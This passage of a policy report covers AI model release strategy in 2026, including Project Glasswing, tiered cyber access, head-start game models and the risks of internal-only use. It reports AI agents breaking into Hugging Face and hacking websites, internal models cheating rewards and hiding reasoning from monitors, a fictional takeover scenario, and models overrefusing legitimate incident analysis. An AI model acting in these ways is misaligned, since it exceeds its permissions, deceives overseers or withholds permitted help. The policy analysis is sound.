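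### Project Glasswing

Anthropic tried giving defenders a model first in 2026, with Claude Mythos Preview. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), staff began using an early version widely on 24 February, after the company's first 24-hour review of whether a model might damage its own systems. Testing then showed that the model could find unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers, and write attacks that used them, without human help.

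On 7 April the company announced Project Glasswing, which gave the model to organisations that build or maintain important software. The launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft, the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organisations also got access. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. Many partners had been using the model for several weeks before the announcement.

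The system card states that Anthropic's written safety policy did not require it to withhold the model. Anthropic decided on its own to make models of this class generally available only once it had safeguards that could detect and block their most dangerous outputs. It planned to try those safeguards on a less capable model first. Glasswing gave partners time to work on their software and Anthropic time to work on its safeguards. Anthropic did not set a date for general release or specify how well the safeguards had to perform.

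After about six weeks, the roughly 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws they rated high or critical in severity. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it had found with Claude Opus 4.6 in an earlier version. Anthropic published few details of the partners' other findings, because describing an unpatched flaw would help attackers. The security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) complained in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* that the company was asking people to trust it and that almost none of the flaws had been patched.

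Outside checks support the claim that most of the findings were real, though the model tended to overrate their severity. Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, and security firms reviewed most of a sample of 1,752 flaws that the model had rated high or critical. About 91% of the reviewed flaws were genuine, and 62% were as serious as the model had estimated.

On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, many of them in power, water, healthcare and communications. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimated that a major attack on most of the partners could affect more than 100 million people, and predicted that many other companies would have models of this class within 6 to 12 months. GLM-5.3, the open-weight model that nearly matched Mythos Preview on a test of writing attacks, came out only about two months later.

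### Repairs fell behind

By May, patching flaws was slower than finding them. Maintainers of open-source projects had patched 75 of 530 high- or critical-severity flaws that Anthropic had reported to them. A serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to send its reports more slowly. Anthropic expected many more patches soon, because most of the reports were still within their 90-day window.

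Few fixes had appeared by the autumn. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counted 37,966 findings in Anthropic's public records, of which Anthropic had marked 217 as fixed. Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security company VulnCheck, concluded that the project was burdening the maintainers it was supposed to help.

The fixes come to about 0.6% of the findings, which understates the project's results because most findings were still waiting to be checked, and maintainers can't repair a flaw that nobody has reported to them. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, counts 7,349 entries in the public register, or 5,276 without duplicates and withdrawn reports. Anthropic had reported nearly all of those 5,276, and maintainers had fixed about 4% of the ones it reported. Even this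 figure may be too low, since some projects patch flaws without announcing it, and Anthropic added many of the entries after September, which left maintainers less time to fix them. However, it marked only 15 more entries as fixed in the two months after September.

Some of the reports were also wrong. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains curl, a widely used program for transferring data, received 45 reports and examined 34. He concluded that 19 were not vulnerabilities and that six were real but of low severity. Checking an invalid report still takes a volunteer's time, so sending more reports can slow down repairs.

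The public register covers Anthropic's scans of open-source code but not the partners' repairs to their own products, which probably went faster. Anthropic reported in May that business customers using the weaker Opus 4.7 had patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks, mostly because they were repairing their own code and did not have to wait for volunteers. When Anthropic (2026) announced a wider security programme in October, it acknowledged that Glasswing had not yet reduced the risk of cyberattacks enough.

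In a limited preview, access alone doesn't give defenders much of a head start. If maintainers can handle ten reports a week, a model that produces a thousand a week gives them little more protection than one that produces ten. Money and staff for checking and repairing flaws might have done more for open-source software than a better tool for finding them.

### Whether Fable 5 was the release

On 9 June Anthropic launched two versions of a newer model, Claude Fable 5 for everyone and Claude Mythos 5 for the Glasswing partners. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the pair explains that they have the same weights. The difference is that Fable 5 has classifiers, programs that check each request and pass anything about hacking, biology or chemistry to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8.

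News reports disagreed about what Fable 5 was. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* and Fortune (2026) treated it as the public release of Mythos, while teiss, a cybersecurity news site, described it as a public version without the cybersecurity capability.

The argument for counting Fable 5 as the release is that the weights are identical and the public got nearly all of the model's abilities other than hacking, such as coding and research. The argument against is that Anthropic had withheld Mythos Preview largely because of its hacking ability, which the public did not get. Because of the classifiers, Fable 5 does about as well as Opus 4.8 on hacking tasks.

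Anthropic's statements fit the second view better. On 2 June it wrote that it and other developers had "yet to develop" safeguards strong and precise enough for a general release of Mythos-level abilities. A week later Dianne Penn, its head of product management for research, told Fortune that the company was releasing Fable 5 because it was more confident in its safeguards. Both statements can be true, because a filter that blocks almost all security work is much easier to build than one that distinguishes attackers from defenders. Penn told Axios that the company was being "deliberately more conservative" and expected to block some legitimate work.

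In this report's terms, Mythos 5 and Fable 5 are one model at two stages of access. Its general abilities were released for general use on 9 June, while its hacking ability stayed in a limited preview. A suspension that the US government ordered on 12 June interrupted access to both versions.

The length of the defenders' head start depends on this choice. Counting from the Glasswing announcement, it lasted 63 days if Fable 5 ended it, or about four months, until GLM-5.3 came out, if only public access to the hacking ability could end it. The longer figure is more useful for judging whether defenders had enough time, although it depends on how well Fable 5's classifiers held, which Anthropic considers extremely difficult but not impossible to break. People who complain that Anthropic held Mythos back too long also have to say which of its abilities they mean.

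### Access in tiers

In August Anthropic began offering the results of Mythos 5's work to customers who could not use the model directly. Companies with enterprise accounts could have the model scan their code and suggest patches, and security firms could build it into their own products. A user of such a product receives a patch or an alert and cannot ask the model for an attack. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that most of the danger comes from direct access, where a malicious user can steer the model.

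This seems right for alerts and patches, but a list of flaws is also useful to an attacker. Anyone can download open-source code, so a criminal could submit a popular program as if it were their own. The service is safer for private code, which outsiders don't have.

On 6 October the company merged Glasswing with its existing scheme for vetted security professionals. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) describes the three levels of access.

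| Level | Work it allows | Who may qualify |
|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Investigating incidents, analysing malicious software, finding and confirming flaws | Organisations protecting their own systems, small security firms, open-source maintainers, and individual researchers with a record of reporting flaws |
| Red Team Access | The same, plus simulated attacks on systems the user is authorised to test | Companies' and governments' own testing teams and security-testing firms, but not individuals |
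| Specialized Access | Testing high-risk systems such as power grids and flight software, with the fewest blocks | A small group that Anthropic vets with the US government, including existing Glasswing members |

Anthropic tested how much the access levels change what a user can do by giving Opus 5.5 five attempts at each of ten multi-stage hacking challenges. Without special access, the filters stopped all 50 attempts at the first request. With Defense Access, four attempts succeeded and the filters blocked the other 46 at some point. With Red Team Access, the filters blocked nothing and 34 attempts succeeded.

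The tiers have no dates, and Anthropic has not said what would lead it to open the top tier to more people. Its next model, Mythos 5.2, was also available only to vetted organisations, because of its abilities in biology as well as hacking, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

### A game between a lab, a defender and an attacker

Landolt and colleagues ask how long a head start should last. They model a contest with three players, in which an AI laboratory moves first and a defender and an attacker respond:

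1. The laboratory chooses a window, the number of weeks during which only the defender has its new model. It can also release the model to both sides at once or give it to neither.
2. The defender and the attacker then race over each software flaw, and each can try one task a week. The defender has to find the flaw, write a patch, test it and ship it. The attacker has to find the flaw and write an attack, or wait for the patch and work backwards from it.
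3. After the patch ships, another ninth of users install it each week. This rate comes from industry data showing that companies take about 63 days on average to repair a flaw.
4. An attacker with a working attack does damage every week, in proportion to the share of users who have not installed the patch.
5. The laboratory picks the window that leaves the defender best off, after subtracting a cost for each week of delay.

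A better model raises each side's chance of completing a task in a given week. Between Claude Opus 4.6 and the next model, Mythos Preview, the estimated chance rises from 22% to 31% for finding a flaw, from 14% to 26% for writing an attack, from 24% to 31% for writing a patch and from 29% to 37% for testing one. A task with a 25% chance of success each week takes four weeks on average, so adding up the average times for each side's tasks gives a rough estimate of how long that side takes.

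| Who has Mythos Preview | Attack ready after | Patch shipped after | Who is ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 11.7 weeks | 13.2 weeks | Attacker, by 1.5 weeks |
| Both sides | 7.1 weeks | 10.2 weeks | Attacker, by 3.1 weeks |
| Only the defender | 11.7 weeks | 10.2 weeks | Defender, by 1.5 weeks |

If both sides get the better model, the defender ships the patch three weeks sooner but falls further behind the attacker, because the attacker has fewer tasks to complete and Mythos Preview improved most at writing attacks. The defender benefits from being more capable than the attacker, however capable both are. Withholding the model from everyone does not give the defender that advantage either.

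The full game, which includes the weeks when users are still installing the patch, has the same pattern. When Landolt and colleagues gave both sides each new model in turn, from GPT-4o to Mythos Preview, attacks became more frequent but the defender's losses barely changed, falling from 13.8 units to 13.2. When the defender had Mythos Preview and the attacker still had Opus 4.6, the defender's losses fell to 9.5. With two flaws to repair, the best window for Mythos Preview was 24 weeks.

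### What the 80 to 95% means

Nobody has measured how likely a model is to help write a patch in a given week. Landolt and colleagues got their estimates by having GPT-5.1 play a panel of five experts, including a malware analyst and a compliance officer. It read the results of hacking and programming tests, along with each model's system card, and converted them into weekly probabilities.

To test whether errors in the panel's estimates would change the answer, Landolt and colleagues drew 150 random sets of abilities around those estimates for each step from one model to the next, and solved the game for every set. Early access for the defender was the laboratory's best choice in 80% to 95% of the draws, and the share was highest for Mythos Preview.

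The percentages show that the result holds up under moderate errors in the ability estimates, but they are not the probability that early access is the right policy. The size of the random errors came from the disagreement among five copies of the same model, which probably share the same mistakes. Landolt and colleagues also assumed the cost of delay, choosing it from the range in which a limited window beats the alternatives, though early access remained best at the other costs they tried for Mythos Preview.

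The length of the window is much less certain than its value, and Landolt and colleagues warn against treating the 24 weeks as a precise duration. With one flaw instead of two, the best window for Mythos Preview fell from 24 weeks to 12. They solved the game for at most three flaws, while Glasswing's partners found thousands.

The defender's losses depended most on the speed of writing and testing patches. Patching speed also limited Glasswing, which suggests that a developer should judge a model's value to defenders by how well it repairs flaws as well as how many it finds.

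The biggest omission is that the attacker could get the new ability from someone else during the window. GLM-5.3 came out well before 168 days had passed.

### The chance that defenders finish first

Commey includes the possibility that attackers get the model, or one like it, during the head start. They may steal or distil it, buy access through an intermediary, or wait for a rival developer to release something similar. A head start succeeds only if defenders finish protecting their systems before attackers get access in one of these ways and before the developer releases the model to everyone.

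The model uses three quantities. Defenders finish at a rate of *μ* a year, so *μ* = 4 means that they take three months on average. Attackers find a substitute at a rate of *λ* a year, and the private window lasts *τ* years. Both rates are constant, which means that someone who has not finished yet is as likely to finish next week as in any other week. The probability follows in four steps:

1. The chance that attackers still have no substitute at time *t* is e^(−*λt*).
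2. The chance that defenders finish in a short interval d*t* around time *t* is *μ*·e^(−*μt*)·d*t*.
3. If the two are independent, the chance that defenders finish in that interval while attackers still have nothing is the product, *μ*·e^(−(*μ*+*λ*)*t*)·d*t*.
4. Adding up these chances over every moment from the start of the window to its end gives

*P* = *μ*/(*μ* + *λ*) · (1 − e^(−(*μ*+*λ*)*τ*))

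The fraction *μ*/(*μ* + *λ*) is the chance that defenders would win a race with no time limit. The term in brackets is the share of that chance that falls within the window.

In Commey's main example, *λ* is 0.95 a year, so attackers need about 12.6 months on average. With *μ* = 4, the fastest defenders Commey examines, a three-month window succeeds 57% of the time and a six-month window 74%. Even an endless window succeeds only 81% of the time. Slower defenders or faster attackers lower all three figures.

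| Defenders finish in (average) | Attackers find a substitute in (average) | 3-month window | 6-month window | Endless window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 12.6 months | 57% | 74% | 81% |
| 4.8 months | 12.6 months | 42% | 60% | 72% |
| 12 months | 12.6 months | 20% | 32% | 51% |
| 3 months | 6 months | 52% | 63% | 67% |
| 24 months | 3 months | 8% | 10% | 11% |

Defenders who need three months to finish their work do better with a three-month window than defenders who need a year do with no end date. A developer that wants the head start to work should put more effort into helping its partners finish than into extending the window. The bottom row shows that a preview can last as long as the developer likes and still protect hardly anyone.

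Open-weight models trail closed ones closely in hacking, so the six-month row is probably more realistic than Commey's 12.6 months. But the constant rate overstates the risk in the early weeks, because a rival that needs six months to build a similar model is unlikely to produce it in the first week. If a similar model arrived after exactly six months, the three-month window would succeed 63% of the time and the six-month window 86%.

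Giving defenders a head start can succeed and still be the wrong policy, because everyone, including defenders, loses the benefits of wider access. Commey compares the social value of four policies across 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Releasing the weights with safeguards was best in 44% of them, early access for defenders in 31%, permanent control by the developer in 18%, and releasing the weights with few safeguards in 7%. These shares depend heavily on the ranges Commey chose, so they are not probabilities. Early access has a lower share than in Landolt and colleagues' results, partly because Commey compares it with policies that release the weights publicly and assumes attackers can find substitutes.

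### When restriction holds back the defenders

Withholding a model delays only people who can't get something similar elsewhere, so it delays a small hospital but not a state agency that can steal or copy the model. Commey shows that restricting a model gives capable attackers an advantage over defenders whenever the attackers find substitutes faster.

Suppose attackers find a substitute for the model at a rate of 2 a year and defenders at 0.5. After a year without a public release, an attacker has an 86% chance of having the ability and a defender has a 39% chance. If the developer had released the model at the start, both would have it, so the release would have added 14 percentage points for attackers and 61 for defenders.

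This doesn't settle the matter in favour of release. If the ability is five times as useful to attackers as to defenders, attackers gain more from their smaller increase than defenders do from their larger one. Commey also separates capable attackers from opportunists, who have little skill or money and would hardly find a substitute, so a public release gives them almost the whole ability at once. Restriction is therefore most useful against opportunists, and a developer that justifies it by pointing to hostile governments should explain why those governments can't get the ability some other way.

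Hugging Face ran into the problem in July 2026, after OpenAI's agents broke into its systems. Its staff first tried to use commercial AI models to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the attacker, but the models refused because the requests contained real attack commands. The team completed the analysis with GLM-5.2 on its own machines. The research model that did most of the hacking, by contrast, had been running with reduced safeguards. Commey cautions that one incident can't show how often such refusals happen, or that a public release would have prevented the break-in.

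Anthropic's Defense Access now covers this kind of investigation, and the company aims to answer applications within a few days. That is too long to wait during an attack, so organisations need approval in advance. Commey recommends that hospitals, power companies and similar organisations also keep a model on their own machines in case a hosted one refuses to help.

### Who is left out

In June Anthropic estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools. Glasswing had about 200 members, at most one for every 500 in that estimate.

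The best argument for such a small group is that its members maintain software that everyone else uses. If Microsoft repairs a flaw in Windows, a dentist's office gets the repair without needing access to Mythos. But this protects only people who install updates, and it doesn't help organisations whose weaknesses are in their own software or in how they set up their networks. A regional water company with a badly configured control system, for example, may gain little from a safer web browser.

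Choosing who gets early access also gives the developer power over the security industry. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that access to models has become a competitive advantage for security companies, alongside talent and data. A firm with Mythos can offer its customers tests that a rival without it can't match. Anthropic would not name the 150 organisations it added in June, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026), so rejected applicants had no easy way to tell whether it had treated them fairly. Keeping the names secret does have a safety benefit, because a public list would show attackers whose accounts are worth stealing.

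Organisations outside the United States face another difficulty because the US government helps to vet applicants for the highest level. NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency reportedly got access in June, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026). A power company in a country on poor terms with Washington may find it harder to get access, although attackers threaten it just as much.

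Newcomers are the individuals most likely to lose out. A researcher can qualify for Defense Access with a record of reporting flaws, but may find it hard to build that record without comparable tools. Anthropic could reduce the problem by publishing its criteria, giving reasons for refusals and reserving places for applicants whom an established organisation will vouch for. It could also keep expanding the services that return only a patch, because they require less trust in each user.

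### Biology has no patch to ship

Developers now restrict biological abilities in a similar way. Fable 5 passed biology questions to a weaker model, and by the time of Mythos 5.1 Anthropic had a separate verification programme for life scientists, as Liu notes in *Anthropic Trusted Access For Claude Mythos 5.1 & Fable 5.1*. The system card for Mythos 5 concludes that, without safeguards, the model could significantly help well-resourced groups that want to cause harm. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 fell below the company's threshold for help with new kinds of weapons, but was much less sure of this than for earlier models.

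Vetting people works much the same way in biology as in software, but a head start works differently. A software company can fix a flaw once and send the fix to millions of machines. Nobody can do that for the human body. Protection against a new disease may require a vaccine or treatment, trials, factories, and people willing to take it. If that took two years on average, and attackers found a substitute at Commey's rate of 0.95 a year, defenders would finish first 18% of the time in a six-month window and 34% of the time with no time limit.

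The 90-day rule also stops making sense for biology. Publishing a software flaw becomes much safer once most users have installed the patch, but instructions for making a dangerous organism could be just as dangerous after 90 days as on the first day. Checking users is also harder. A security tester can prove that a client has authorised the test, but a scientist developing a vaccine and someone planning an attack may ask similar questions about the same virus, and there is no owner whose permission would distinguish them.

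The closest thing to a patch is an update to the software that DNA suppliers use to screen orders. A developer could give these suppliers early access to a new model so they could find and close gaps in their screening, probably in weeks rather than years. This head start would not help against attackers who can avoid the suppliers that screen.

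## What is lost when a model is held back

Holding a model back to give defenders a head start delays access for everyone else who could have used it. It also puts outsiders at a disadvantage, because the developer's own staff usually keep using the model, often to build the next one.

### What users go without

Medical research gives a vivid example of what can be lost through delay. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay that argues for slower progress, Dario Amodei (2026), who runs Anthropic, recalls that his father died of a disease that became curable only a few years later.

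Holding back a model delays a cure by less than the length of the wait, because laboratories already have an older model. If a new model made a laboratory 20% faster, the laboratory would do in six months what takes 7.2 months at its old speed. If it got the model six months late, it would need about one more month to finish the same work. For a disease that kills 120,000 people a year, a cure that arrives a month later means 10,000 more deaths. This estimate assumes that laboratory work sets the pace. If patients are waiting for factories or regulators, a faster laboratory saves fewer of them.

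A developer can avoid much of this loss by holding back only the dangerous functions, as Anthropic did with Fable 5. But filters have drawbacks. In September 2026 Anthropic updated Fable and Mythos partly because customers had complained that the model refused too readily, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026).

The loss also depends on what else people can use, and the public loses little when a close substitute exists. Anthropic held back its first Claude for about six months, just before ChatGPT came out, because it was unsure how safe the model was and did not want to start a race. Amodei said in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series* that this had "real commercial consequences". The delay mostly hurt Anthropic, since the public soon had ChatGPT.

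Safety researchers outside the companies have no good substitute for a model that is held back, because they want to study the newest model's own faults. Amodei's essay makes a strong case, perhaps unintentionally, for giving them access. He thinks slowing down in 2023 would have made little sense, because studying alignment (getting AI to act as people intend) on the weak models of the time was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He writes that today's models are full of lessons about what goes wrong. If so, researchers limited to older models are missing some of the best evidence.

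Small firms outside a preview also lose. Like the security companies without Mythos, they may have to compete against a better model than any they can buy.

### When waiting makes the jump bigger

Whether holding models back makes the eventual release a bigger shock, as some people object, depends on how the developer waits. Suppose it finishes a model every two months, each 5 points better than the last on some scale of ability. If it releases every model four months late, the public still gets steps of 5 points. If it releases nothing for eight months and then puts out its newest model, the public has to adjust to 20 points at once.

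A constant delay can still leave the public further behind over time if research speeds up. If models improve by 5 points every two months, a four-month delay means a gap of 10 points. If AI doubles the speed of research, the same delay means a gap of 20 points. As research speeds up, the length of the delay therefore becomes a worse measure of what outsiders are missing.

### How wide the gap was in 2026

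In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed a model it called "Model 2" and had no plans to release. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that Anthropic staff used it "heavily" for coding, data generation and tasks the model carries out by itself. Anthropic told Axios that it routinely trains exploratory versions it doesn't intend to release.

The size of Model 2's lead depends on the measure. *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026) calculates that Model 2 was only about a month ahead on a general index of ability. On a test of how well a model can substitute for Anthropic's own researchers, it scored 62.8%, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5. The test is somewhat noisy, since the older Mythos Preview had scored 54.8%, but an 8-point lead over the best earlier result is probably too large to be noise. Model 2's lead seems to have been widest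 in AI research, the ability that helps a company pull further ahead.

According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), Claude wrote a "large majority" of the code that went into Anthropic's production systems and had already made the company's AI research significantly faster, though Anthropic did not think it was twice as fast. The company was also less sure of its assessment of Model 2 than of earlier models, because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements.

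By November the gap had apparently grown. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reported from more than two dozen sources that both companies had models far more powerful than the ones they sold. One of Anthropic's mathematicians had used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a problem more than 150 years old. An unreleased OpenAI model had helped prove hundreds of other results.

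The public benefited from these proofs without having the model, since anyone can read them. In some fields, a developer could share much of a model's value by publishing its results. But the developer then chooses the questions, and a mathematician with a different problem has to wait.

### The argument against delaying only the public release

*AI 2027*, a fictional forecast by the AI Futures Project, describes a company that uses AI to build ever more capable AI until people lose control. A post on one of the project's blogs, *Beware delaying public deployment*, applies the same worry to release dates. It appeared around the end of June 2026, when staff at Anthropic had been using Mythos Preview for four months and the public still could not. The author is concerned with two disasters: an AI system might seize power for goals that no human shares, or a few people might seize power with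 its help. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. A company uses a new model internally, and the model can do AI research by itself. It helps to build a more capable successor.
2. The model that does the research largely determines the successor's goals. If its own goals are bad, or serve only a handful of people, the successor's will probably be bad in the same way.
3. The company releases the successor. If the successor is able and inclined to take over, it does. If not, the company puts it to work on the next model and the cycle starts again.
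4. The disaster therefore happens after a public release, but its cause lies in the earlier internal work.
5. Delaying only the public release leaves that work untouched, and the delay has costs of its own.

The author doubts that testing the successor and refusing to release it would work. The successor might behave well until it was released, or outmanoeuvre the people who wanted to stop it. Rivalry between companies or countries could push leaders to release something so useful. The successor might also escape, or a thief might steal its weights and run it elsewhere.

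In *AI 2027*, a model called Agent-4 takes over its developer's research in late 2027 and builds Agent-5. Leaders of the company and the government soon defer to Agent-5, and one of its descendants kills off humanity in 2030. The author remarks that by then it is far too late to intervene.

The author argues that delaying a model's release leaves the public uninformed, because people who haven't used the newest models can't understand or respond to what is coming. Delay also concentrates power in the few organisations that have those models, and postpones useful applications, such as tools that help people reason and coordinate or that speed up safety research. The author tentatively concludes that developers shouldn't delay public release unless they also slow development and internal use, and thinks that Anthropic should have released Mythos soon after training it.

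For the same reason, the author is wary of rules that take effect at release. The EU's AI Act, California's SB 53, New York's similar RAISE Act and proposals to make developers liable for harm might all delay release without slowing internal work. This criticism is a little unfair to SB 53, which also covers the risks of internal use.

METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* shares the premise about internal use but proposes a different remedy. METR points out that someone can steal an unreleased model, staff can misuse it in secret, and it can pursue its own goals inside the company. It adds that training is harder to reverse than release, because a company that withdraws a model from public use still has weights that thieves may want. METR therefore asks companies to test for dangerous abilities before widespread internal use, guard the weights better and disclose more,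 none of which requires an earlier release. Accepting the AI Futures Project's position requires also believing that outsiders must use a model themselves before they will understand it.

### The author's own doubts

Delaying a release probably reduces misuse over weeks or months. Over one to five years the effect is less clear, because early release shows people the dangers and lets more defenders prepare. The author thinks that if the worst misuse will eventually involve weapons invented by far more capable AI, a society with long experience of strong models will cope better.

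A developer could also permanently keep the models it releases to the public well behind its most capable ones, to give defenders as big an advantage as possible. The author thinks this might be the best protection against misuse in the near to medium term, but it would cost a lot of money and require great discipline. A single lapse would expose an unprepared public to several advances in capability at once.

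Faster research by rivals is, in the author's view, plausibly the biggest drawback of early release. Rivals can use a released model to automate their own research, or train their models on its answers. Dangerous models then arrive sooner, and the leading company loses some of its lead. Filters that block the model's use for advanced AI research could reduce the effect, and Anthropic has begun trying them.

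This drawback weakens the argument more than the author acknowledges. As Bostrom's discussion of pauses showed, a company needs a lead to slow its internal work, and early release uses up that lead. So the author's preferred policy of slowing everything becomes harder to carry out if companies follow the author's second choice in the meantime.

The remaining doubt is political. Delaying a public release might get a company or government used to delay, and lead to limits on development and internal use. The author asks advocates of delay who hope for this to acknowledge it, at least to themselves.

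### What those who favour delay can answer

People who favour delay can first point out that the argument against it is about a model that can do AI research without people. In August, AI had not yet doubled the speed of Anthropic's research, but models could already break into computers. The author judged that Mythos posed no significant risk of a global catastrophe, but a model can do enormous damage to hospitals and banks without causing one. For the models of early 2026, a few months' delay gave real protection, and the risk it created was still mostly in the future.

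That answer is getting weaker. Amodei writes that progress has been much faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because AI has become better at building the next generation. The benefit is also temporary, at least for hacking, because open-weight models trail closed ones by six to seven months, according to Epoch AI.

Companies sometimes delay a model's development as well as its public release. OpenAI reported that its August warning about Astra held up both the model's release and much of its training and testing, and that the company moved safety and alignment work to its newly secured computers first. This is some evidence that a delay can be a first step towards wider restraint.

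Advocates of delay can also argue that people need information more than access. IAPS's *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* sets out one standard for the reports on internal use that three sets of rules now require. Outsiders know about Model 2 only because Anthropic described it in such a report. The break-in at Hugging Face, the event that did most to change minds in 2026, involved a model that no customer had. Amodei gives it as one of his two reasons for wanting to slow down.

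But the break-in had a victim outside OpenAI, so OpenAI could hardly have kept it quiet. Companies also can't report problems they haven't noticed. thezvi points out that Anthropic's models had unintended internet access 141,006 times during an evaluation and hacked real websites in three incidents. Anthropic found out only when OpenAI's troubles prompted it to go back and look. Its August report also covered events only up to 15 July, which is a long delay when models improve this quickly.

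Embedded evaluators are also an imperfect substitute for public use, partly because companies limit their access to protect intellectual property, according to thezvi in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*.

Amodei's position comes closest to the AI Futures author's condition. He wants companies to slow the improvement of their models as well as release them carefully, and he thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels could greatly reduce the danger if researchers spent it on alignment. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposes a law with speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds its successors without people, but he rejects a complete pause. Anthropic was using Model 2 heavily only weeks before the first of these essays appeared, which raises the question of when it will slow its own research.

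### Keeping the strongest models inside for good

In November 2026 some employees at both companies were considering making the delay permanent. Mills reports that many of them no longer believed their strongest models could be released safely, and that colleagues were debating whether to keep future ones for internal use. Some thought researchers could solve the problems, while others wanted to stop training new models altogether.

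They worried mainly about control. In reinforcement learning, more capable models are better at getting the reward by cheating, sometimes by bypassing safety measures. The strongest internal models had also begun to hide their reasoning or write a misleading version of it for their monitors. One researcher expected models smarter than people to "be able to trick us successfully". Several employees feared that executives would put profits first.

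OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. This addresses concerns about a reckless launch but not about what the models do inside the company. Anthropic replied directly to the proposal: "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." A spokesperson said the company's responsibility began in training and covered its own use, and that it might slow down or hold back even when that was expensive. Anthropic had delayed the early training of one recent model to improve security.

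Anthropic's reply is right about the risk these employees described. A model that can deceive its monitors is probably more dangerous near the company's training code and passwords than in a customer's chat window. Keeping the model inside the company protects well against criminals, but they are a different problem. It may even concentrate the danger there, because a company that can't sell a model has to earn back its cost some other way, and AI research is the obvious use. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a paper from Apollo Research, had warned that companies automating their research in private could accumulate power without anyone noticing.

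Business Today's *Stop training new models* describes a compromise in which companies offer their strongest models only through products for business, science and mathematics. Customers would get many of the benefits, and the company would have a reason other than research to run the model, but the internal risk would remain.

### Three orders of release

A developer's staff usually use a model first, and the developer can also give chosen outsiders access before the public. For models that can nearly or fully automate AI research, the AI Futures post favours releasing the model to the public before the company uses it for that research.

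| Who goes first | Risks it lowers | Risks it raises |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's staff | Misuse by outsiders, and public harm from faults that staff can find | A flawed model may shape its successor unseen, and few people know what is coming |
| Chosen outsiders | Attacks that defenders can prepare for, and mistakes that the company overlooks in its own model | Partners may leak access, and the chosen firms gain an advantage over others |
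| The public, before use in AI research | A hidden lead inside the company, and a successor built by a model that few people have examined | Misuse, faster research by rivals, and public harm from faults that nobody found first |

Releasing a model to staff first makes it easy to stop using it, as OpenAI did with its long-running model. But "internal use" can mean fifty people testing a model under close monitoring, which is a safeguard, or a thousand copies of it writing the next model's training code, which is what the AI Futures author fears.

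Selected outsiders have rarely been the first to use a model. Anthropic's staff, for example, were already using Mythos Preview widely when the Glasswing partners got it. The author thinks that limiting access to selected outsiders misses most of the benefits of a public release. That seems right for public understanding but less convincing for finding a model's hidden faults, since a few evaluators who can read training records may well learn more than a million people making everyday requests. These evaluators would be most useful before wide internal use begins, which is also when METR wants the tests.

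Releasing a model to the public first would produce far more evidence of its faults, since a rare fault that staff might not see in a month could appear on the first day of public use. But public use could still miss the faults that matter most for the model's successor, because ordinary conversations rarely resemble AI research and no member of the public gives the model access to the company's training systems.

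The order would also change a company's incentives. If it could not use a model for research until the public had it, its engineers would have a strong reason to finish the safeguards, and an equally strong reason to declare them finished too early. Rivals could use the model for AI research as soon as its maker could, or sooner, unless filters stopped them. Some time would also have to pass between the release and the start of research, because people would learn little from the release if the research began the next day.

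Some models might be too dangerous to release to the public in any form. Under this order, the company could not use them for AI research either, so the release decision would also slow development. The author suggests that even training such a model might be too dangerous, since it could escape or persuade people to use it.

Any of these orders would be difficult to enforce because outsiders can see when a company releases a model, but not when it starts using the model to develop its successor, unless they have access to the company's internal records.

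## When governments decide the release date

In June 2026 the United States government began to decide when AI models could reach the public. It made Anthropic withdraw a model three days after its launch and asked OpenAI to hold back another. Earlier that month the president had signed an order under which federal review of new models would be voluntary.

### The 30 days in the executive order

On 2 June 2026, Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It gave several agencies 60 days to develop a classified test of models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which does electronic spying and protects government networks, decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model".

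The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework that lets a developer do three things:

- ask the government whether a model it is still building is covered
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days
- work with the government to choose "trusted partners" that get the model early, partly to protect critical infrastructure.

Accounts differ on when the 30 days of government access end. *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access* (Washington Examiner, 2026) says they end at the model's broader release. *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI*, a guide by Hayes, Jolson and colleagues at the law firm Fenwick, says they end at public release. But the order gives the government access to developers' models "before they plan to release such models to other trusted partners". *President Trump Signs Executive Order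 Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, a summary from the law firm Taft, reports this correctly.

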